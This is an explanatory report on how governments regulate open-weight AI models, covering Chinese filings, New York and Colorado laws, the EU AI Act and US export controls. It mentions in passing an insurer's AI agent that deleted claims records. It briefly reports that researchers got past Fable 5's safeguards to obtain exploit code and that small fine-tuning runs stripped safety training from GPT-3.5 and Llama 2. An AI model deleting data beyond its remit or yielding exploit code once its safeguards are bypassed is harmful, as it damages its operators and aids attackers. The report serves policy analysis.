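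In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must make two filings. It files its algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the service with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). Under separate rules on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, the company that supplies the technology may also have to file its algorithm, in addition to the company that offers the service (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

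The rules are lighter for a service built on another firm's model. If the model already has a filing and the service reaches it through an interface, the company only has to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Services already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Under a similar rule, Cursor's customers might have known about Kimi from the start, provided that the rule required the name of the base model and not just Cursor's name for its own version.

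| Date | Services filed, running total | Applications registered, running total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The first two filing totals come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the December 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). MLex also reports that 330 registrations were added in 2025, which implies that there were 105 a year earlier. The April figures are the February totals plus the 72 filings and 49 registrations in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, assuming that no service had left the list.

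The Chinese term for this process means filing for the record, but the process works much like licensing. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average time for a filing to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which suggests that companies can't simply submit a form and start. A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. It also called for companies that build on someone else's model to choose one that already had a filing.

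The growth in filings shows that established companies file, but not how many services operate without filing. The tests also deal largely with the content a model generates, including on politics, so a filing is weak evidence that an agent will handle a customer's database safely. The Measures do not cover use of the weights abroad, so Fireworks can run Kimi K3 for American customers without filing anything in China.

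Officials can suspend a service or order it to correct a fault. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked, and China already has the national filtering system to do that. Few democracies have such a system or would want to build one.

### New York City's duty to audit hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes duties on deployers without requiring prior approval from the city. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, but they don't have to file anything with the city.

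The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

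In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The rate for audit reports was hardly better among employers that had openings in the city at the time (14 of 267).

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and some may have sent notices only to people who applied. Others had decided that the law did not cover them, which was easy to do because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties because one describes its hiring process differently. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions,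 23 said the law did not apply to them.

*Null Compliance* is named for outsiders' inability to tell whether an employer broke the law or was never subject to it. A register of tools would have reduced this problem, because the city could have checked the customers that vendors named against the employers that filed.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, since it could be used against them in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. Those fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

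New York City was unlikely to impose penalties under its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined two years of enforcement, up to June 2025, and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

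This is evidence against a vague duty that almost nobody enforced, not against every duty that officials check afterwards. The law had some effect, since one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But it requires employers to vouch for software they mostly rent, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's system or training data. An employer that ran an open-weight model could at least let the auditor test the model directly.

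### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have covered many more decisions. It would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it narrower but still significant for the systems it covers.

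*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* (葉, 2026) describes the duties in Colorado's new AI law. A deployer must tell people before it uses an automated system to help decide about their job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain within 30 days what part the system played. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision. The system's developer must give deployers instructions and describe the system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data.

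A deployer can carry out these duties with a downloaded model. A lender does not need to know how Alibaba trained Qwen to explain how it used the model in refusing a loan, or to have an employee review the case. The developer's duties are harder to carry out. If the lender built the loan tool itself, it would probably have to write the documentation, but it could not list categories of training data that Alibaba had never disclosed.

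Companies don't have to file anything in advance, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before it faces a penalty, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise is not binding and gives businesses no basis for planning. The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations.

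The start date may change. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April. Crenshaw and Zweifel-Keegan, who wrote later, both still treat 1 January as the compliance date.

Colorado, like New York, has difficulty deciding when its law should cover software. SB 26-189 applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general's first draft offered both a low and a high threshold for that phrase. California's driverless permits similarly exclude driver-assistance systems that need a person to control or monitor the car. In each case, a company can avoid the rule by keeping a person in charge. That makes people safer if the person checks what the machine does, but a recruiter who approves 500 rankings in an afternoon probably isn't checking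 them.

### Licensing the release of a model

A government could instead require developers to get permission before releasing a model. US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do this for advanced models and, according to Transformer, create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress had not passed it by 4 December 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would also have let the government block models. That draft would have overridden state AI laws, while the MONITOR Act would leave stronger ones in place.

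Some people think the United States already has a form of release licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the White House's voluntary review framework a "de facto AI model licensing system". The framework's text is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

Licensing a model's release requires far fewer decisions than licensing its deployment, because one decision about the model could replace thousands about the companies that might use it. The developer would also have to provide evidence that no deployer possesses. Of the licences described here, only a release licence could keep a dangerous model away from an anonymous attacker.

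However, a release licence lets officials control open weights only before they are released. When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, the DMV could take them off freeways the same week. If somebody found a dangerous ability a month after a model's weights were released, officials could punish the developer or forbid further releases, but they could not recall the copies. Officials who know this might refuse any model about which they had serious doubts.

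Like other American rules on developers, the MONITOR Act could hardly bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot, so if an American model were refused a licence, deployers might use a Chinese model instead. Permits for deployment avoid that problem, because a driverless taxi in San Francisco needs a permit wherever its software comes from.

### Where licensing works and who escapes it

Licensing has worked best where officials can see the activity and only a few companies carry it out. Driverless taxis have number plates and use public roads. Medical devices reach patients through hospitals that want to see their clearance. The company behind a popular Chinese chatbot has to advertise to attract users, which also makes the chatbot visible to the regulator. These companies can also afford the tests and have a lot to lose if they start without permission.

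Suppose that 50,000 companies each needed a licence for an AI agent built on an open-weight model, and that each application took one official two weeks to review. About 2,000 officials would need a year to review them all once, and many of the agents would have changed by the time they finished. A government could reduce the work by licensing only the most dangerous uses, such as controlling power stations or setting drug doses, where it already supervises the operators.

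Internal use is the largest gap in these rules. China's filing rules and California's permits both concern services or vehicles that the public encounters, so neither would cover the insurer whose agent deleted its claims records. Local Law 144 does apply inside companies, but its record shows that outsiders can learn little about software they cannot see. Existing supervisors can do better without a new licence. A bank examiner, for instance, can ask for a list of models during a routine inspection.

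Small operators are hard to fit into any of the three methods. A two-person company that sells a screening tool built on Qwen could not afford testing equivalent to 50,000 miles of driving. If the law required it, the company would close or carry on without telling anyone. Free online registration would take little effort and would give the regulator a name and address, making any duty imposed later much easier to enforce. But the operators who take the least care are the least likely to register.

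Services run from abroad that deal directly with the public can avoid all of these requirements. Colorado can fine a local employer that uses a foreign hiring tool. But if an overseas company runs an altered copy of Kimi as a therapy chatbot and Coloradans visit its website, the state has no local deployer to fine and no permit to withdraw.

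## How the EU AI Act divides duties over open models

The European Union's AI Act covers developers, integrators and deployers, including companies that offer AI in Europe from abroad. Most duties fall on the "provider", which for a model is normally its developer. An AI system is a working product built around a model, and its provider is the company that sells the system or puts it to use under its own name.

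Suppose the German company from the earlier examples builds a triage tool that ranks emergency department patients by urgency. It starts from a 70-billion-parameter model that a laboratory in Singapore trained on 15 trillion tokens and published under the Apache 2.0 licence. The laboratory has no office in the EU. The company trains the model further on 10 million tokens of hospital notes and sells the tool to a public hospital.

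### The exemption for free systems

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act, with large exceptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, the practices prohibited by Article 5, or systems that come under Article 50. Article 50 sets transparency rules for chatbots and for systems that generate text, images or sound. Few products built on a language model therefore escape the Act altogether, and the exemption is more useful to developers of tools such as free spam filters.

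It does not help the German company. Annex III of the Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so the tool would be high-risk even if the company gave it away and published the code.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5 that affect publishers of image generators. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A publisher breaks these bans if it intends the system for that purpose. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such results "without requiring significant technical modification" and the publisher has not added reasonable safeguards.

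A publisher whose safeguards fail only after somebody retrains the model therefore has a defence. The defence would be much weaker if users could remove the filter by deleting a line of code. The regulation's preamble also states that what a publisher can reasonably do about later misuse depends on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Anyone who uses a system to make such images breaks the ban, however good the publisher's safeguards were.

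### Lighter duties for free models

The Singapore laboratory published a model, not a system, so different rules apply to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. Uploading such a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market, and the provider is the uploader, not the repository.

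Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including the training process and test results, for the authorities;
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the model is open-source, however, the provider does not have to keep the documentation, inform integrators or appoint a representative, and its only remaining duties are the copyright policy and the training summary.

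The German company thus loses information the Act would otherwise entitle it to, and has nobody in the EU to ask for it. The stated reason for the exemption is that a model with public weights, architecture and usage information is already highly transparent. Yet the European Commission keeps the other two duties because an open licence does "not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data. That is a good argument for requiring the training summary, and an equally good one for telling integrators more about the data.

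To qualify, a model has to be open in a fairly strict sense. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute it, although the licence may contain proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because large hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot would then have to give integrators the full information and appoint a representative in the EU, while the laboratory in Singapore has to do neither because its licence is more generous.

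### When a free model loses its relief

The exemptions also do not apply if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The provider cannot avoid this classification by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe.

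A common estimate of training compute is six operations multiplied by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to process the token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. By this estimate, the Singapore model took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

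Kimi K3 is harder to classify, because very large models often use only a small part of their parameters on each token, and only that part counts in the estimate of training compute. If Kimi K3 used 2% of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be almost exactly 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The 2% and the 30 trillion tokens are only illustrative, but the answer depends heavily on these two numbers, which the developer knows best.

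Under this line, providers must give integrators documentation for larger, more dangerous open models but not for smaller ones. The German company might therefore find it easier to complete its paperwork with a riskier model.

### The one-third rule for modifiers

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

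| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The German company's training | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The German company is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000 and would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

Much smaller amounts of training can change how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments that show this. Qi and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by training it on ten harmful examples, and Gade and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Harmless data can weaken safeguards too, so the German company's 10 million tokens could easily have a similar effect without anyone intending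 it.

The Commission chose computing power anyway because modifiers can estimate it without running a battery of tests. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. The Commission also thinks the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a change above the threshold. This implies that developers should plan for smaller changes, and those whose models pose systemic risk must assess the risks of such changes. But the Singapore laboratory's model is below the systemic-risk level, so the laboratory has no such duty. If somebody removes the refusals from its model and uploads the result, the rules on general-purpose models require neither that person nor the laboratory to assess the danger.

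According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, first suggested a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for models without systemic risk. That is 700 times lower than the final threshold for the Singapore model, but the German company would still have been about 700 times below it. A threshold low enough to include the company would also cover many of the hobbyists and small firms behind the 100,000 Qwen derivatives.

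The Commission accepts that few modifications now use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on further training. Cursor's Composer 2 apparently already does. Cursor says the Kimi base accounted for only a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor added about three times the original amount, which makes it a model provider if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. Its duties would cover only its own changes, and they would tell customers little about Kimi, because the detailed documentation is for the authorities and for companies that build Composer into other systems.

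If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing power it took to train the original model, a fallback threshold applies, which for models without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations. The German company would reach it after about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Modifiers therefore become responsible much sooner when the original developer keeps its training figures secret.

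The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer trains its model further, or has someone do so on its behalf, it is still the same model. This makes it harder for a developer to shift its duties to a subsidiary, a tactic that Williams and colleagues had worried about.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the one-third figure is only an indication, so the European Commission could in principle pursue someone who used very little compute to make a model much more dangerous. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Anyone below that figure could reasonably say that they relied on the Commission's advice.

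### How an integrator becomes the provider

The German company has no duties as a model provider, but it has many as the provider of the triage tool. It must manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation and instructions, and design it to keep logs and allow staff oversight. It must then declare that the tool complies with the Act. Article 10 also sets standards for the data used to train a high-risk system, including checks for bias.

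A company can also become a provider without building a system. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital bought a general writing assistant and set it up to rank emergency patients, it would be the provider of a triage system.

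The assistant's original provider would then have to give the hospital documentation, describe known failures and provide access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Sellers of general-purpose tools have a strong incentive to add that sentence to their terms, which would leave the hospital without the provider's help.

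Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. People who publish free components need no such agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of components and made breaches of this paragraph punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

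So the Singapore laboratory does not have to prepare information for integrators in general under Article 53, but it does need a written agreement with any that build its model into a high-risk system. The laboratory may have thousands of users and no staff to negotiate with them. The Apache licence is in writing but promises no information or help, so it probably would not be enough. The laboratory could publish a standard agreement next to the weights, and the AI Office may recommend voluntary terms for supplier contracts. Until developers do something like this, an integrator that cannot get an answer risks breaking the rule, because it cannot make the agreement alone.

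### What the hospital has to do

Deployers can carry out most of their Article 26 duties without knowing anything about the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* first requires them to use the system according to the provider's instructions. The hospital must also monitor the tool's performance, keep its logs, report serious problems and assign competent people to oversee it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, employers must tell workers before they use or are subject to a high-risk system at work, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. A public hospital may not use a tool that is missing from the EU's database.

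These duties depend on the instructions. If the company does not know that the base model handles, say, Turkish notes badly, it cannot warn the hospital, and nurses who follow the instructions will still get bad rankings for some patients.

Deployers may also neglect the parts they do control. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act says that many of them regard the Article 26 duties as the vendor's job. The vendor can then say that it depends on the developer. To stop this, an authority will have to ask each party for records of its own work, such as who checked the tool's rankings and how often they overruled it.

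### Dates and enforcement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. National Law Review warns companies that the delay is not a general pause, since other parts of the Act already apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
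| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on systems that make intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit and triage |
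| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

No authority has yet been able to enforce Article 25 or 26 against the provider or deployer of a high-risk system. The Commission's main powers over model developers include fining them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requiring them to recall a model from the market. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too little time to judge how strictly it will treat open models.

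The triage tool is probably a medical device as well as an Annex III system. Under the Digital Omnibus, such a tool must pass the assessment for medical devices. The Omnibus does not expressly settle which date applies, so the company would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

The company also has a reason to put its system on the market before the rules start to apply, because high-risk systems already on the market by then do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. Open weights make this exemption easier to exploit, because the company can keep the same model file for years, whereas the provider of a closed model may withdraw it. In this case, the system would still have to comply by 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, even if its design had not changed.

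### If the laboratory does not answer

By 2027 the German company will need a file that satisfies the outside body assessing medical devices, but the company has only some of the information the file requires.

| What the company needs | Who has it | How the company can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs, outputs, abilities and limits | The laboratory | Read the public documentation, which the laboratory must publish to keep its exemption |
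| A general account of the training data | The laboratory | Read the public summary |
| The exact data and how the laboratory filtered it | The laboratory | Ask |
| Results of safety tests | The laboratory | Ask, or run its own tests |
| What the hospital notes changed | The company | Compare the model before and after training |
| How often the tool ranks patients wrongly | Nobody yet | Test it on past cases |

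If the laboratory does not answer the company's emails, the company can complain to the AI Office, because the Act gives that right to businesses that build on a general-purpose model. The complaint would be straightforward if the laboratory had never published a training summary. It would be weaker if the company only wanted more detail, since Article 53 does not require the laboratory to provide it. Once Article 25(4) applies, the company could also complain about the missing agreement.

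The German authority that supervises the tool can also ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model if it cannot finish an investigation without it. But the laboratory has no representative, and perhaps no assets, in the EU, so the AI Office could fine it and might be unable to collect. The AI Office's strongest measure, taking the model off the EU market, would harm the German company more than the laboratory.

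The company's position would be worse still if the laboratory had clearly excluded the EU from its licence, as the Chinese company Tencent has done with several of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, an integrator that builds such a model into a system for the EU becomes the provider of the model too. It would then have to summarise training data it had never seen, and would probably breach the licence as well.

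In practice, the company's best options are to test the model thoroughly or to choose another one. It could pick a model from a developer willing to sign an agreement, or a closed model whose provider has to supply the information. Either is much cheaper before the company has built the tool, so it should write to the laboratory first.

### Does the Act put duties where control lies?

Supporters can argue that this division matches what each party controls. The company chose the model and its purpose, the hospital decides how much its nurses rely on the rankings, and developers of the most powerful models have to test them before and after release. The company also saved money by taking a free model, so it seems fair for the company to do the checking that a paid supplier might have done.

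Most of what the company declares concerns the finished tool, which it can test, though critics can fairly object that part of the declaration covers something it cannot inspect. If the company runs the tool on 3,000 past cases and finds no dangerous mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below one in 1,000, provided that future patients resemble those in the test. It does not need the laboratory's training records for this, and it may learn more from its own tests than from the laboratory's, which probably did not involve emergency patients.

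The complaint is much stronger for faults that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal. If the model ranks patients wrongly only when a rare phrase appears in their notes, testing another 3,000 cases will probably not reveal the fault. The data standards in Article 10 raise a similar difficulty, because the company can check its hospital notes for bias but not the laboratory's 15 trillion tokens, and the Act does not make clear how far up the supply chain those standards extend. The company could still be liable for an injury under the Product Liability Directive. If the tool is a medical device, the company's security duties come from the EU's medical-device rules, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover such devices.

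The EU could help integrators by requiring every commercial developer of an open general-purpose model to publish its test results and known failures, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Integrators would not have to repeat the same tests, and publishing the results would cost little if the laboratory had already run them. Requiring new tests would cost more, and a laboratory that earns nothing from European users might exclude the EU instead, which would leave the German company with the model provider's duties too.

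## Export controls and the exemption for published models

The EU can do little about a laboratory in Singapore once Europeans have downloaded its model. The developer's own government can act earlier by forbidding the developer to send the model abroad. The United States has long used such export controls on weapons and advanced chips, and for 18 days in 2026 it used them on two AI models. But its rules generally do not cover anything already public, so a developer can escape them by publishing the weights.

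### How US export law works

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains how three departments share responsibility for export controls. The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Most commercial AI falls under Commerce, whose main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the detailed regulations.

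BIS keeps a list of controlled items, such as advanced AI chips, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. Other controls depend on who will receive an item or what they will do with it, and can apply even if the item is not on the list. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions, and an exporter usually needs a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, even an ordinary office computer. End-use controls require a licence if the exporter knows that an item will help with certain activities, such as a chemical weapons programme. BIS can also send a company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that a particular export needs a licence.

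Sharing technology within the United States can count as an export. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

Some of these rules already bind companies that deploy AI. Just Security points out that they cover controlled technical information whether a person or an AI produced it. If an American drone company uses Kimi K3 to design a guidance part, it may need a licence before emailing the design to a foreign client.

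### The published exclusion and the encryption disputes

The regulations do not apply to most technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Library books and files on open websites both count. Requiring a licence to send such material to Beijing would achieve little, because anyone there can already read it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the exclusion reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

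Encryption software showed in the 1990s how hard it is to control something that people can copy. The United States then classed strong encryption as a munition and readily approved only weak versions for export, typically those with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university computers to find such a key in three and a half hours.

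Much stronger encryption was already available for free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have recovered the copies already released.

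The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning thousands of printed pages of its code that had been legally exported from the United States.

Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish encryption code without a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it set no binding precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let anyone post encryption source code online after telling officials where to find it. Later that year, however, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*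 that the First Amendment protects source code.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration made the first attempt to control exports of model weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

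Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies could not send the model weights it controlled to the third tier, which included China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the first tier of close allies could store them, and their data centres had to meet strict security standards.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. An American laboratory would have needed a licence to send a very large model privately to a partner in Beijing, but not to publish the same file for anyone in China to download. The exemption made little difference at first, because the largest well-known American open model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken only about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. BIS also did not intend to control any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release,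 including a Chinese one, would have weakened the case for controlling closed models.

In May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. That August, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the government also opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the rule was never enforced.

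### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending against cyberattacks. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

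The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the flaw was minor. But if its tests were right, the order withdrew a heavily guarded model while anyone could still download an unguarded one that could do the same task.

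Commerce eased the order on 26 June, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.

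Commerce's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests BIS lacked that power. Commerce also relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the order to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

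Commerce could argue that giving someone access to a model also gives them its technology, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation. *Harvard Law Review* considers this a considerable stretch. People can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Giving a foreigner the weights themselves probably would count, unless they were already public.

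The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that officials can inspect. A user can disguise their location, and an American can forward a model's answers to a foreigner, so there is good reason to doubt that a hosting company could serve only Americans. But the order did stop the models within hours, because one company operated them and had a lot to lose by disobeying.

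Suppose Commerce had sent the same letter to Amazon a month after Amazon published its open-weight model, Ergo. Amazon could have stopped running Ergo on its own cloud or added a new filter like Fable's, but neither step would have affected the copies on other people's machines.

### Licensing publication and the First Amendment

To control Ergo effectively, Commerce would have had to act before Amazon published it. The government can do this in practice when the developer is American. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would defeat the purpose of open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

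Requiring permission to publish also raises a constitutional objection. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, which helped persuade judges in the encryption cases that it is speech. The argument is weaker for weights, because training produces them automatically and people can't read ideas in them directly.

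In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965. The censor must decide quickly and prove that the film is unprotected, and a judge must be able to review the decision promptly. A private letter that takes effect at once and gives no detailed reasons would fall well short of this standard.

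Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government could still regulate some of what the weights do. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of its function. The government might have a stronger case for restricting a dangerous model than a DVD program, if it had evidence of the danger.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that made Kimi, has no First Amendment rights of its own because it is foreign and operates abroad. Its American users may still have a First Amendment claim against a ban on downloading the model, because in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld people's right to receive foreign political mail without first asking the post office for it.

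### Controls that still work after release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Existing regulations cover several activities that might be such chokepoints.

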